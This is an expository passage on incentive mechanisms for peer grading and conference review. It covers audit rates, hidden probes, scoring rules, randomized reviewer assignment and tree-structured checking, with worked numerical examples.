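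Experts are usually the most accurate source to check reports against, and the most expensive. In the peer-grading system in *Mechanical TA 2* (2021), a teaching assistant marks the assignment with the same rubric as the students, then uses a different rubric to mark the students' reviews out of ten. The second step should reduce false penalties, because the assistant can give credit for a well-argued review that arrived at a different mark. It also takes longer and gives the assistant's own tastes more influence. Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021), in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, object to having chairs rate conference reviews because it adds to their workload. Experts may also favour friends or mark down rivals, so the organiser should hide the authors' names from them where possible.

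A second review by an ordinary reviewer takes about as much work as the first. Arbuzov and colleagues use a working figure of three hours per conference review, and duplicating the review of a tenth of the papers at NeurIPS 2021 added about 10 percent to the committee's workload. The second reviewer may also have the same motives as the first. If both compete with the author, both may mark the paper down, and their reports will match when audited. Unless the second reviewer has no stake in the result and a reason to be careful, honesty is at best an equilibrium and no longer a dominant strategy.

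A probe is an item whose grade the organiser already knows and which reviewers can't tell from the others. The organiser needs to get a good evaluation of it only once and can then use it to check many reviewers. Several experts can agree on the grade in advance, which reduces noise. Organisers may be tempted to choose clear-cut cases, but these reveal little about how a reviewer handles borderline ones. Probes are also better at catching carelessness than spite. A reviewer who marks down only her rivals will grade a probe honestly if she knows that it isn't a rival's work. The organiser can reduce this problem by taking probes from the current submissions and having experts evaluate them before the reviewers start. Reviewers who recognise a probe, or hear about it from others, can evade the check altogether.

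### Waiting for the outcome

Later outcomes are easy to collect, but they can be extremely noisy. Cortes and Lawrence counted the citations that the 2014 submissions had received after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations on a logarithmic scale was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The figure for accepted papers may be low partly because they all had fairly high scores, but paying reviewers according to citations would still mostly reward luck.

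The decision can also change the outcome. Acceptance brings a paper more readers, and a rejected grant proposal may never produce a result to check. People can also manipulate outcomes. Srinivasan and Morgenstern describe a proposal by de la Rosa and Szymanski in which authors bid citations to have a paper published and recover the bid from the citations it later receives. Authors would then have a reason to cite their friends and ask their friends to cite them in return.

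### Paying by what later reviewers conclude

Some organisations review the same item several times anyway, so they could use the final verdict as a reference. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026) models an analyst who makes a yes-or-no report that a chain of reviewers can overturn. Let S be the chance that a correct first report leads to a correct final verdict, and R the chance that later reviewers correct a mistaken first report. Let Δ be the amount by which careful work raises the chance of a correct first report, and κ the burden of that work on the analyst.

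If the organisation learns the truth and has kept the first report, it can compare the two directly, which requires a bonus of κ/Δ. Adding the later reviewers' verdicts can't improve this direct audit. If the organisation has lost the first report, it can pay the analyst when the final verdict is correct, which requires a bonus of κ/(Δ(S − R)). If it has the first report but never learns the truth, it can pay when the first and final verdicts agree, which requires κ/(Δ(S + R − 1)). In the notation used for audits, R corresponds to d and 1 − S to f, because a mistaken report ends in a mismatch with probability R and a correct one with probability 1 − S.

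The table gives the bonuses in Ye's numerical example as multiples of the direct-audit bonus. In that example, each reviewer sees only the previous verdict and some new evidence.

| Number of later reviewers | R | Bonus for a correct final verdict | Bonus for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 15 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 139 | 2.0 |

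After many reviews, the final verdict is almost equally likely to be correct whether or not the analyst was careful, so its correctness is a poor measure of the analyst's work. Agreement with the final verdict becomes a better measure, because reviewers have had more chances to overturn a mistake. If S exceeds R and S + R exceeds 1, agreement becomes the cheaper basis for payment once R reaches one half. But if the first report is so convincing that every later reviewer copies it, agreement is useless as a measure because it is guaranteed, while the correctness of the final verdict is as informative as a direct audit.

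Ye assumes that the analyst may be lazy but never lies, and that later reviewers want only to be right. A dishonest reviewer could choose lies that later reviewers are unlikely to notice, so R may be lower for lies than for honest mistakes.

### Testing a reference before using it

An organiser can compare references with a small pilot before relying on one:

1. Rule out any referee who has a stake in the result or who would see the reports first.
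2. Take a random sample of items and ask people with nothing to gain to review them carefully. Get the references separately. The share of these honest reports that the audit would penalise is an estimate of f.
3. Replace each honest report with the kind of lie that seems most likely, such as a mark 20 points lower, and compare it with the same reference. The share of lies that the audit would penalise is an estimate of d. This step needs no new evaluations.
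4. Calculate d − f separately for each grade and for any type of item on which the referee might be biased. Then try reports based only on a superficial cue, such as length or a language model's score. If these match the reference as well as the careful reports do, choose another reference.

For payment by later review, Ye suggests estimating S and R from past cases in which the truth eventually came out.

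If a pilot with 200 items penalises 20 honest reports and 160 lies, the estimated gap is 0.7, but it could easily be off by 0.09. Planning for a gap of 0.61 raises the minimum audit rate from 0.286 to 0.328.

The organiser can then compare costs. Suppose an expert charges 160 per item and is right 90 percent of the time, while an ordinary reviewer charges 40 and is right 70 percent of the time. By the first table, the organiser has to audit a quarter of the reports with the expert, at an average cost of 40 per report, or half of them with the ordinary reviewer, at an average cost of 20. Using the ordinary reviewer raises false penalties from 25 to 150 per 1,000 honest reports. Having another ordinary reviewer confirm each mismatch reduces that to 45 and raises the average cost only to 26, if the two reviewers' errors are independent.

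## Making careful reviewing worth the effort

So far we have assumed that the reviewer knows how good each item is and only has to decide whether to report it truthfully. In practice she has to read the essay first. This takes time and effort, which we denote by c, and she can avoid it by guessing or by judging from something easy to see, such as length or formatting.

The deterrence condition still applies, with c in place of the gain from lying. But guessing is hard to deter because guesses are often right, which makes the gap between d and f much smaller. Suppose careful reports contradict the reference 18 percent of the time. If most essays are good, a student who marks every essay "good" without opening it might contradict the reference only 26 percent of the time. The gap is then 0.08, compared with 0.6 or 0.7 for the deliberate lies in earlier examples.

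### The smallest audit rate that pays for reading

The standard model comes from *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* and its journal version, *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2019). A reviewer can learn about an item from a careful evaluation, which takes effort c and tends to agree with the reference, and from a superficial cue, which takes no effort and is the same for everyone who glances at the item. The reviewer can read the item and report honestly, read it and report something else, or skip the reading and report whatever seems most likely to be rewarded.

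The organiser pays an amount y that depends on the reference if it audits the report, and a constant W if it doesn't. P now stands for the chances of agreement and disagreement, so let x be the audit rate. The reviewer expects

- x·E[y if careful] + (1 − x)W − c if she reads and reports honestly, and
- x·E[y if guessing] + (1 − x)W if she sends in her best effortless report.

W appears in both lines, so it has no effect on the choice. The smallest audit rate at which reading pays is therefore the x that solves

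x·E[y if careful] − c = x·E[y if guessing]

This is the paper's Lemma 1. Neither side depends on what other reviewers do, so careful, honest reviewing is a dominant strategy above this rate. The lemma assumes that a reviewer who has read the item does best to report what she found, and that a reviewer certain of an audit would choose to read.

In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) mainly study audit rates that vary with the report, but they also turn the lemma into a formula for two grades. The grades are "good" (a) and "poor" (b), and "good" is more common. An audited reviewer gets R for matching the reference and nothing otherwise. P_aa is the chance that two careful evaluations of the same item both come out good, P_bb is the chance that both come out poor, and P_ab is the chance that the first is good and the second poor.

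A careful reviewer matches the reference with probability P_aa + P_bb. The best guess is always "good", which matches whenever the reference is good, with probability P_aa + P_ab. Reading therefore raises the chance of a match by P_bb − P_ab, and it pays if xR(P_bb − P_ab) is at least c. The smallest audit rate is

x = (c/R)/(P_bb − P_ab)

P_aa has dropped out because reading an item that the reviewer finds good doesn't change her report, since she would have written "good" anyway. Reading matters only when she finds the item poor. It then gains her the reward if the reference agrees and loses it if the reference is good.

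Suppose that 80 percent of items are good, that the reviewer and the reference are each right 90 percent of the time, and that R is 25c. Then

- P_aa = 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.65
- P_bb = 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17
- P_ab = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

Reading raises the chance of a match by 0.08, from 0.74 to 0.82, so x is 0.04/0.08, or 0.5. The organiser has to audit half of all reports, even though the reward is 25 times the cost of the work.

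### When no audit rate is enough

An audit rate can't exceed 1, so if P_bb − P_ab is less than c/R, reading isn't worth the effort even when the organiser audits everything. In the example, R has to be at least 12.5c.

A larger reward solves that problem only if P_bb is larger than P_ab. Suppose 95 percent of items are good and everyone is still right 90 percent of the time. P_bb falls to 0.05 and P_ab stays at 0.09. A reviewer who reads an essay and finds it poor now has only a 36 percent chance that the reference will agree. She does better to write "good" whatever she finds, so she has no reason to read, and raising R strengthens her incentive to write "good" without reading.

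A little algebra shows when this happens. If a share q of items are good, the reviewer is right with probability α and the reference with probability β, and their errors are independent, reading raises the chance of a match by

(2β − 1)(α − q)

So simple matching can reward only reviewers who are right more often than someone who always writes "good". Zarkoob and colleagues' basic formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate, but the audit rate needed depends heavily on accuracy. With the original numbers, a reviewer who is right 95 percent of the time needs an audit rate of 0.33, one who is right 85 percent of the time needs a rate of 1, and one who is right 80 percent of the time won't read however high the rate is. A perfect reference has a much smaller effect, lowering the standard reviewer's rate from 0.5 to 0.4.

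Zarkoob and colleagues also extend their model to unequal reviewers by giving them separate audit rates, but the organiser then has to know how accurate each reviewer is. The organiser can estimate this by having students mark some pre-graded assignments first. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, describe this as a way to screen out weak graders, but they note that a student may try hard on the screening test and stop trying afterwards.

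A cue that takes little effort to check raises the required audit rate only if it is right more often than always writing "good", which is right 80 percent of the time. A cue that is right 70 percent of the time therefore makes no difference. If a cue is right 85 percent of the time, its accuracy replaces q in the formula, and the audit rate has to rise to 1.

A lazy reviewer may also want to help a friend. Suppose turning a friend's "poor" into a "good" is worth 2c to her. If she writes "good" without reading, she saves c and gains 2c in the 26 percent of cases where she would have found the essay poor. The audit rate needed to make her read then rises from 0.5 to 0.76. Spite is less of a problem. At a rate of 0.5, writing "poor" on a rival's essay without reading it is worthwhile only if marking down a good essay is worth more than 8.1c to her, because her report will usually differ from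 the reference. An audit rate set only to deter laziness therefore gives reasonable protection against spite but none against favouritism.

### What the effort costs

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* minimises the number of audits and treats rewards as costing nothing, since students get grades and online reviewers get points or badges. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, object that this ignores the size of the payments. If payments can grow without limit, the audit rate can be as low as the organiser likes, because doubling R halves x.

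The following calculation, which is original to this text, uses the two-grade example and sets R just high enough to make reading worthwhile at each audit rate x, so R = 12.5c/x. Under the rule "paid only when audited and matching", a careful reviewer's expected payment is 0.82xR, which is 10.25c at any audit rate. Under "paid unless an audit finds a mismatch", she loses R only if the organiser audits her and the reference disagrees, so her expected payment is R(1 − 0.18x), or 12.5c/x − 2.25c.

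| Audit rate | R | Paid only when audited and matching | Paid unless an audit finds a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5c | 10.25c | 10.25c |
| 0.5 | 25c | 10.25c | 22.75c |
| 0.25 | 50c | 10.25c | 47.75c |
| 0.1 | 125c | 10.25c | 122.75c |

Even the cheaper rule pays a reviewer ten times c, the reviewer's cost of doing the work. Someone who guessed would earn 9.25c, so the organiser pays that much for matches anyone could get by guessing and only c for the reading.

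The second rule involves the same trade-off as the bonus in the earlier section. If an audit costs 200c, the audit rate that minimises total cost is 0.25, and the organiser spends 50c on audits and 47.75c on the reviewer for each report. The total is about half the cost of evaluating every item directly.

### Paying more for the rarer grade

Simple matching pays a reviewer as much for a lucky guess of "good" as for a well-founded "poor". A better payment rule would give less for agreeing on the common grade.

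The theory of scoring rules offers a way to find one. A scoring rule rewards a forecaster according to the belief she reports and what then happens. It is proper if reporting her true belief always gives her the highest expected score. For an audit, the reviewer could report the probability that the reference will be good, and the organiser could subtract the squared error from 1 and multiply the result by R to set her reward. This quadratic rule is proper, so a reviewer who has read the essay has no reason to move her report towards the common grade.

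But a proper rule can still give a reviewer little reason to read the essay. A reviewer who hasn't opened it can report 0.74, the overall chance of a good reference, and expect 0.81R. Reading adds only 0.054R to that, less than the 0.08R it adds under simple matching. The quadratic rule therefore needs an audit rate of 0.73 instead of 0.5.

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, asked which proper scoring rule rewards effort most when payments must stay between zero and a maximum. If the reviewer predicts a single quantity, the best rule makes her expected score a V-shaped function of her belief. The score is lowest at the belief she would hold without reading and rises in a straight line on either side.

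With two grades, the V pays R for matching on "poor" and 0.35R for matching on "good", where 0.35 is the frequency of poor references divided by the frequency of good ones (0.26/0.74). Always writing "good" and always writing "poor" now both earn 0.26R on average. Careful reviewing earns 0.40R, so reading adds 0.138R and the audit rate falls to 0.29. Rewards fall even more. Under "paid only when audited and matching", a careful reviewer expects 2.9c instead of 10.25c, because guessing earns so much less.

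The payment rule from the NeurIPS example, which subtracts chance agreement, achieves a similar result in a different way. Dasgupta and Ghosh devised this correction for comparing reviewers with each other. The organiser doesn't have to know how common each grade is, but needs a second report from the same reviewer and a reference for an item she didn't evaluate. The payment can be negative, so under limited liability the organiser has to shift and shrink it to fit between 0 and R.

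The next table compares the four payments. The first two columns of numbers use the standard example with a maximum payment of 25c. In the second, reviewers can also see a cue that is right 70 percent of the time and adds nothing to a careful reading. The last column gives the smallest maximum payment that works when 95 percent of items are good, there is no useful cue, and the organiser audits everything.

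| Payment for an audited report | Audit rate, no useful cue | Audit rate, cue right 70% of the time | Smallest maximum payment, 95% good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | 0.50 | 0.50 | No payment is enough |
| Quadratic score | 0.73 | 0.92 | 130c |
| Matching corrected for chance | 0.39 | 0.78 | 33c |
| Matching weighted by rarity | 0.29 | 0.58 | 28c |

Weighting by rarity looks best when reviewers have no cue to an essay's quality, but it can lose that advantage when they have a moderately informative one, such as length. Under simple matching, the cue doesn't help a reviewer who skips the reading, because "good" is still the best guess for a short, badly formatted essay. The other payments reward anything that helps predict the reference, so a reviewer who goes by length earns some of the reward for reading. With such a cue, simple matching needs the fewest audits in this example.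 An organiser who can measure the cue can probably do better by setting the weights separately for, say, long and short essays, so that knowing the length doesn't help.

### If the organiser has the frequencies wrong

Zarkoob and colleagues' model assumes that the organiser knows how common each grade is, which they list as a limitation. This limitation is serious for simple matching. If 85 percent of items are good but the organiser planned for 80 percent, the audit rate has to be 1, and at a rate of 0.5 reviewers don't read at all. With weights set for 80 percent, the required rate rises only from 0.29 to 0.41.

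Li and colleagues suggest estimating the average from past references and reports, and prove that an error of ε in the estimate lowers the reward for effort by at most 3ε, as a share of the maximum payment. When the reward for reading is only 0.138 of the maximum, an error of 0.05 could in principle eliminate it. The loss in this example is usually much smaller, but it depends on the direction of the error. If good references make up 74 percent, an organiser who believes 72 percent needs an audit rate of 0.30, and one who believes 76 percent needs 0.35. Guessing low is safer, because guessing high overweights the rare grade, which makes it profitable to write "poor" on everything.

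### Reviewers who care about more than the average

All these calculations assume risk-neutral reviewers, which is a strange assumption for students, who often care about getting from a B to an A and not about the points in between. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows how a payment that works on average can fail when reviewers are not risk-neutral. The paper studies reviewers whom the organiser compares with each other, but the argument also applies to audits. Suppose a student needs the full R to reach the next letter grade, so that 0.35R is worth nothing to her. She gets R 17 percent of the time if she reads and reports honestly, but 26 percent of the time if she writes "poor" without reading.

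The solution is to use a lottery. A match on "poor" still wins R, while a match on "good" gives a 35 percent chance of R. The student gets either R or nothing, and careful, honest reviewing gives her the best chance of R, whatever her attitude to risk. Whether that chance is worth the effort still depends on how much she values the prize. Zhang and colleagues credit the idea to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, who proposed it in 2005 for people who dislike risk.

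The lottery adds luck, which makes the payments a worse measure of who did good work. When each reviewer has many items, Zhang and colleagues reduce the luck by splitting the items into groups, running a separate lottery for each group and averaging the results.

Some organisers deliberately make rewards depend on rank. Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang and Schoenebeck that, under limited liability, prizes for the highest-scoring reviewers can elicit the same effort for less money than payments proportional to the score. They also note that if only the top reviewer wins, reviewers may do better with reports that make their scores more variable, even if those reports are less honest.

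### More than one level of effort

Real reviewers can put in partial effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that their results survive if accuracy and cost both rise in proportion to effort, since a reviewer then still prefers full effort or none. But the last hour of reading is usually more tiresome than the first. Suppose that reading a fraction e of her essays costs a reviewer ce² per essay on average, and that she guesses on the rest. At the audit rate given by Lemma 1, she reads only half of them. The organiser must double the audit rate or the reward to get her to read them all.

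If effort instead makes each judgement gradually more accurate, a reviewer who improves from 50 percent accuracy to 80 percent earns nothing extra under simple matching, because always writing "good" would have paid as much. The corrected and weighted payments reward every improvement in accuracy. This seems a good reason to prefer them when no low-effort cue is available, even if the organiser can afford the extra audits that simple matching needs.

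Effort costs also differ between people and between items. *Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading* (2018) lets graders choose how reliable to be, at an effort cost that depends on the exam, since a half-empty script takes less time to mark. The graders know these costs, but the course designer doesn't. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) studies workers who get paid for matching each other, and finds that each payment level sets a threshold that determines who makes an effort. Audits create a similar threshold. In the standard example, a reviewer reads if her effort cost is at most 0.08xR, and guesses otherwise. So if an organiser plans for the average effort cost, everyone who finds the work harder than average will guess. Raising R would get them to read, but it would also overpay the rest.

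### Rubrics with many criteria

Most assignments are judged on more than one criterion. Li and colleagues found that scoring each criterion separately and averaging the scores can be very inefficient. Suppose there are ten criteria, each equally likely to be met or not. Reading settles each one with probability 1/10 and otherwise reveals nothing about it, and the reference is always right. Averaging then gives a reviewer who reads only 0.05R more than one who guesses, because the reader is also guessing on most criteria. With R at 25c, the audit rate has to be 0.8.

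Li and colleagues would let the reviewer choose which criterion counts. Reading gives her a 65 percent chance of settling at least one criterion, and choosing that one raises her chance of a match from 50 to 100 percent. Reading is now worth 0.33R, so an audit rate of 0.12 is enough to make it worth the effort. When some mistakes are rarer than others, this kind of rule gives the largest rewards for spotting the rare ones.

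The weakness is that a reviewer who finds one clear mistake on the first page can stop reading. Li and colleagues assume that she reads either the whole submission or none of it, so the problem doesn't arise in their model. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) drops that assumption and lets her decide separately how much work to do on each task. According to Li and colleagues, its rule requires several correct predictions instead of one, which gives her a reason to keep reading.

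## Assigning reviewers and items so that few audits reach everyone

Several of the examples so far needed audit rates between 0.3 and 0.5, which could mean re-marking 30 to 50 essays in a class of 100 students. The instructor's workload also depends on who reviews which essays, because the instructor can use one reference to check every reviewer of the same essay.

Suppose 100 students each write one essay and review five, so that every essay has five reviewers. If the instructor re-marks a random share p of the essays, a student who reviews K essays has about a 1 − (1 − p)^K chance of being checked at least once. With p at 0.1 and K at 5, re-marking ten essays checks about 41 percent of the students.

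The instructor can check more students with the same number of audits by choosing which essays to audit before assigning reviewers. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, suggest picking some "peg" items and giving each to a separate group of reviewers. In this class, the instructor would pick 20 essays, give each to a different five students, and then assign the other 80 so that everyone reviews five essays in total. Re-marking the 20 pegs checks all 100 students, whereas re-marking 20 random essays would check about 68. Fewer than 20 audits could not check everyone, because each essay has only five reviewers.

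This has to happen before the students get their essays. Once the assignment is fixed, finding the smallest set of essays that reaches everyone is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. De Alfaro and colleagues point to fast methods that find a set at most K times as large as the smallest one. That guarantee doesn't help here, because with K at five and a smallest set of 20 essays, it still allows a set as large as the whole class.

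Although pegs reach every student, they don't add any deterrent for a student who marks down one rival. She cares only about the chance that the instructor re-marks that essay, which is 20 percent with or without pegs. Pegs also don't raise the average penalty for guessing if students lose a fixed amount for each mismatch, because either way the instructor checks an average of one of each student's five reports. They help when a student has a single bonus to lose, because a second mismatch then adds no penalty. They also spare the instructor complaints about who got checked.

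### What random assignment adds

Apart from the pegs, the simplest way to hand out the essays is at random. A student then can't choose to review a friend or a rival, and in a class of 100 she has about a 5 percent chance of getting any particular rival's essay. Random assignment also exposes all reviewers to the same risk of an audit.

Paul et al. (2025), in *Optimizing Peer Grading*, found three alternatives to random assignment in the literature on student peer review: matching by competence, matching by social ties, and letting students bid for the work they want to review. Unlike random assignment, bidding gives students a choice in what they review.

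Conferences can't assign papers purely at random, because many reviewers wouldn't understand the papers they got. Their software usually scores how well each reviewer fits each paper, partly from the reviewer's own bids, and picks the assignment with the highest total score. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used data from ICLR 2018 to simulate a reviewer who bids for one target paper and against all the others. A reviewer whose past work made them the eighth-best match for a paper never got it without bidding, but always got it by bidding this way. Even the hundredth-best match got the paper more than a quarter of the time.

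Jecmen and colleagues cap the probability of every reviewer-paper pairing. A linear program finds the probabilities that give the best expected match within the cap, and a lottery then draws an assignment with those probabilities. With a cap of 50 percent, the ICLR assignment kept 90.8 percent of the best possible match quality. They also divided the reviewers into random groups of 15, standing in for institutions, and kept members of the same group off the same paper, which did not reduce match quality further.

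A cap gives reviewers fewer opportunities to gain from misreporting, and it makes a reviewer's promise to an author less valuable because she may never get the paper. But once she has the paper, she gains as much from misreporting as before, so deterring her takes the same audit rate.

Computation is no longer much of an obstacle. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that handles more than 20,000 papers and 20,000 reviewers in under 20 minutes. The method also discourages assigning past co-authors to the same paper, or letting two people review each other's papers after bidding for them, both of which a cap alone permits. Separating co-authors also helps audits if the organiser plans to use one reviewer's report as the reference for another's.

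### Why the instructor's work grows with the class

In *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015) calculated how much grading an instructor has to do when students would rather not read the essays they review. In their one-level scheme, the instructor grades a random share p of the essays. A student loses w times the squared difference between the grade she gives an essay and the instructor's grade. If the instructor hasn't graded that essay, the scheme uses the average of the other students' grades instead.

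The danger is that everyone gives an essay the same grade D without opening it, when it is really worth q. Suppose one student considers reading it, at an effort cost of c. She expects a comparison with q if the instructor audits the essay and with D otherwise, so her best report is a compromise, (1 − p)D + pq. This reduces her expected loss by wp²(D − q)² compared with reporting D. To make reading worthwhile whenever the shared grade is wrong by s points or more, the instructor therefore needs

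p > √(c/(ws²))

The square root comes from the comparison with other students. If unaudited reports earned a fixed amount instead, the student would report q and reduce her loss by wp(D − q)², so p would only have to exceed c/(ws²).

In the paper's example, grades run from 0 to 10 and reviewing counts for a quarter of the total, so w is 0.25. A review takes five minutes, which a student could have spent raising her own total by 0.0625 points. To rule out errors of one point, p has to exceed 0.5. With a fixed reward for unaudited reports, a p of 0.25 would be enough.

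De Alfaro and colleagues conclude that an instructor with 100 students, each reviewing five essays, needs to grade at least 13 essays, which looks too low. Grading 13 gives each student an even chance of having at least one review checked, but p in their theorem is the chance that the instructor grades a particular essay. The instructor would have to grade 50 essays to raise p to 0.5.

Either way, the work grows in proportion to class size. With 10,000 students, the instructor would have to audit about 1,300 essays instead of 13, or 5,000 instead of 50. Larger rewards would reduce the share of essays audited, but an instructor can put only a limited part of the grade at stake.

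### A tree of reviewers

De Alfaro and colleagues arrange the class as a tree with the instructor at the root, so that students check one another and the instructor checks only the students directly below. If everyone reviews five essays, there are five students in that first level, 25 below them, then 125, then 625. Each student grades one essay that the person above her also grades, and her penalty is the squared difference between their two grades.

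The organiser builds the tree from the bottom. For each student, the organiser randomly picks one of the essays she is grading and also gives it to the student above, without telling either of them which essay they share. Everyone does the same job, and nobody has to review a review. The instructor grades five essays, which is enough for 780 students. Another level would add 3,125 students without giving the instructor more work.

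The argument for honesty works by induction from the top of the tree. The instructor grades accurately. A first-level student knows that the instructor will grade one of her five essays but not which one, so she does best to grade all five accurately. A second-level student can work this out, so she expects accurate grades from the student above her and faces the same choice. The same reasoning applies at each level below, so honest grading is the only equilibrium. Giving everyone full marks can be an equilibrium when students are checked only by each other, but here the first-level students would abandon it.

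Honesty is a dominant strategy only on the first level, though. A student on a lower level who expects the student above her to inflate grades does best by inflating the grades she gives too.

The tree must also give reviewers enough incentive to read carefully. Each report has a one-in-five chance of being compared, so the penalty for a careless grade must be more than five times the effort it saves. This threshold is the same at every level of the tree and for any class size.

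### How errors travel down the tree

The induction above treats a careful student's grade as correct, but de Alfaro and colleagues (2016) allow for mistakes. If there are two possible grades and the student above is wrong with probability e, the gap between d and f shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e. The student below then has less reason to be careful, makes more mistakes, and is a worse check on the next level.

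A large enough penalty stops this decline. To keep the error rate below ε on every level, the penalty has to be at least

Km/(1 − 2ε)

where m is the marginal effort of reducing the error rate when it is already at ε. To show what can happen with a smaller penalty, de Alfaro and colleagues use reviewers for whom each halving of the error rate takes the same effort. The table works out their example for five essays each and an instructor who makes no mistakes. One halving costs 0.69 units of effort per essay, and the target is an error rate of 10 percent, which requires a penalty of 62.5.

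| Level | Error rate, penalty of 62.5 | Error rate, penalty of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 9.9% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 27.3% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 31.4% |
| 6 | 10.0% | 38.5% |

Errors level off at 10 percent with the larger penalty but keep growing with the smaller one, until students on the seventh level are about as accurate as if they had guessed. An organiser who tried the smaller penalty on a two-level tree could easily think it was adequate.

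Numerical marks with a squared penalty are safer in this respect because random errors don't weaken the incentive, just as they don't with an instructor's marks. But bias still passes down the tree, since students do best by copying any generosity they know of in the level above. De Alfaro and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that biases average out to zero.

Students also have to know which level they are on. In a class of 780 with only five students under the instructor, a student who doesn't know her level has a 0.6 percent chance of being one of them. If she thinks everyone else is giving the same grade without reading, she will do so too, which makes this an equilibrium. Telling students their level removes that equilibrium. It is better if they don't know who is above or below them, because they might agree on grades in advance.

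### Hidden probes and corrected grades

The instructor can also limit their work by having many students review the same few audited essays. In the extreme case, all 100 students review one essay, and the instructor checks everyone against a single reference. But a fifth of the class's 500 reports then go to an essay whose grade the instructor already knows.

Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath (2018), in *Incentivizing Effort and Precision in Peer Grading*, accept this kind of duplication and use it to correct the grades as well as to reward the graders. Their mechanism, TRUPEQA, works as follows:

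1. The teaching staff grade a few of the submitted papers, which become the probes.
2. Each student gets an even number of papers to grade, never including her own. Half are probes, and she can't tell which.
3. The staff compare her grades on the probes with their own. Suppose two probes are worth 60 and 70, and she reports 66 and 74. Her bias is the average gap, which is 5. Without it, her errors are +1 and −1. Her reliability is the number of probes minus one, divided by the sum of the squared errors, or 1/2 = 0.5.
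4. The mechanism subtracts her bias from her other reports, so an 80 counts as 75.
5. A paper's grade is a weighted average of its corrected reports and the usual class average. Each report's weight is the square root of the reviewer's reliability, here 0.71. Suppose another reviewer's corrected report is 71 with a weight of 0.25, and the class average is 65 with a weight of 0.1. The paper gets 73.1.
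6. The author can ask for a regrade, in which case the staff determine the true grade. If nobody asks, the mechanism treats the grade it calculated as true.
7. The student's bonus is proportional to her marginal contribution, meaning how much her report reduced the squared error of the final grade. Suppose a regrade gives 74. The squared error is 0.8 with her report and would have been 22.2 without it, so she contributed 21.4.

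Under this scheme, a student gains nothing by being harsh or generous to everyone. If she adds ten points to every report, her estimated bias rises by ten and the grades don't change. She also isn't punished for naturally marking high.

Students benefit from grading precisely partly through the bonus and partly through the regrades, where the benefit depends on rivalry. *Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading*, the journal version, explains that a careless report is as likely to push a rival's grade up as down. The rival will appeal against a grade that is too low and keep one that is too high, so carelessness helps rivals on average. This incentive requires a student to care at least as much about her own score as about everyone else's combined. It also depends on the square root in step 5. A statistician would weight reports by reliability itself, but among weighted averages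 only the square root guarantees that students benefit from precision whatever the size of the bonus.

The number of probes doesn't have to grow with class size. If each student grades four papers, the assignment method in the journal version can work with as few as three probes. The drawback is that students spend half their reviewing time on papers that already have a grade.

Two probes per student are also very few for estimating both bias and variance. If the student in the example had reported 65 and 75, both gaps would have been 5, her estimated variance would have been zero, and the formula would have given her report infinite weight. If a student's errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, the bias estimate from two probes is typically off by 5.7 points, so subtracting it makes her grades more accurate only if her true bias is larger than that.

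The model assumes that students treat every paper alike, so it doesn't cover a student who marks down a single rival. The rival's paper has a one-in-two chance of being a probe, in which case the staff's grade stands and the student's lie only makes her look unreliable. Otherwise, once her usual bias is subtracted, her false report counts in full unless the rival appeals.

The guarantee that students benefit from being precise whatever other students do also assumes that precision takes no effort. For cases where it takes effort, the journal version changes the bonus so that the best balance between accuracy and effort is an equilibrium. This guarantee is weaker because striking that balance is sure to be a student's best choice only if the other students do the same.

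### Turning checked reviewers into references

*Deep Bayesian Trust* (Goel and Faltings, 2018) combines known items with a chain of reviewers. It is designed for online workers who each answer many short questions. The organiser gives a few workers a mix of new questions and questions with known answers, and uses the known answers to estimate how accurate each of these workers is. Their answers to the new questions then serve as references for the next group, whose answers serve as references for the group after that.

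Unlike the tree, this method corrects for the reference's errors. Suppose half the items are good, and Ann has turned out to be right 80 percent of the time on both good and poor items. Ben agrees with her on 74 percent of the items they share. If Ben is right with probability b, he agrees with Ann when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.8b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.74

and b is 0.9. Had Ann been right 95 percent of the time, Ben would have agreed with her on 86 percent of the items, and the estimate would still be 0.9.

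With two grades, Ben's reward is proportional to his accuracy on good items plus his accuracy on poor items, minus 1, so he gets 0.8 times the amount the organiser has set. As with matching corrected for chance, someone who always answers "good" or answers at random earns nothing on average. Workers are useless as references only if their answers have no connection with the truth, so Ann doesn't have to be honest to be useful. If she reversed every answer, the organiser would find that she was right only 20 percent of the time and could learn as much from her as before.

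Honest effort is Ben's best choice whatever Ann does, provided that he treats all his items alike, can do better than chance, and can earn enough to make up for the effort. His bonus doesn't have to grow as direct checks become rarer, as it would in an ordinary audit scheme.

The proof assumes that each pair of workers shares a very large number of items. In a simulation, the method still separated honest workers from the rest when only five workers received the 30 known items. Those five became references for 25 more workers, who became references for another 125, who became references for another 625. The four-level tree has the same number of people.

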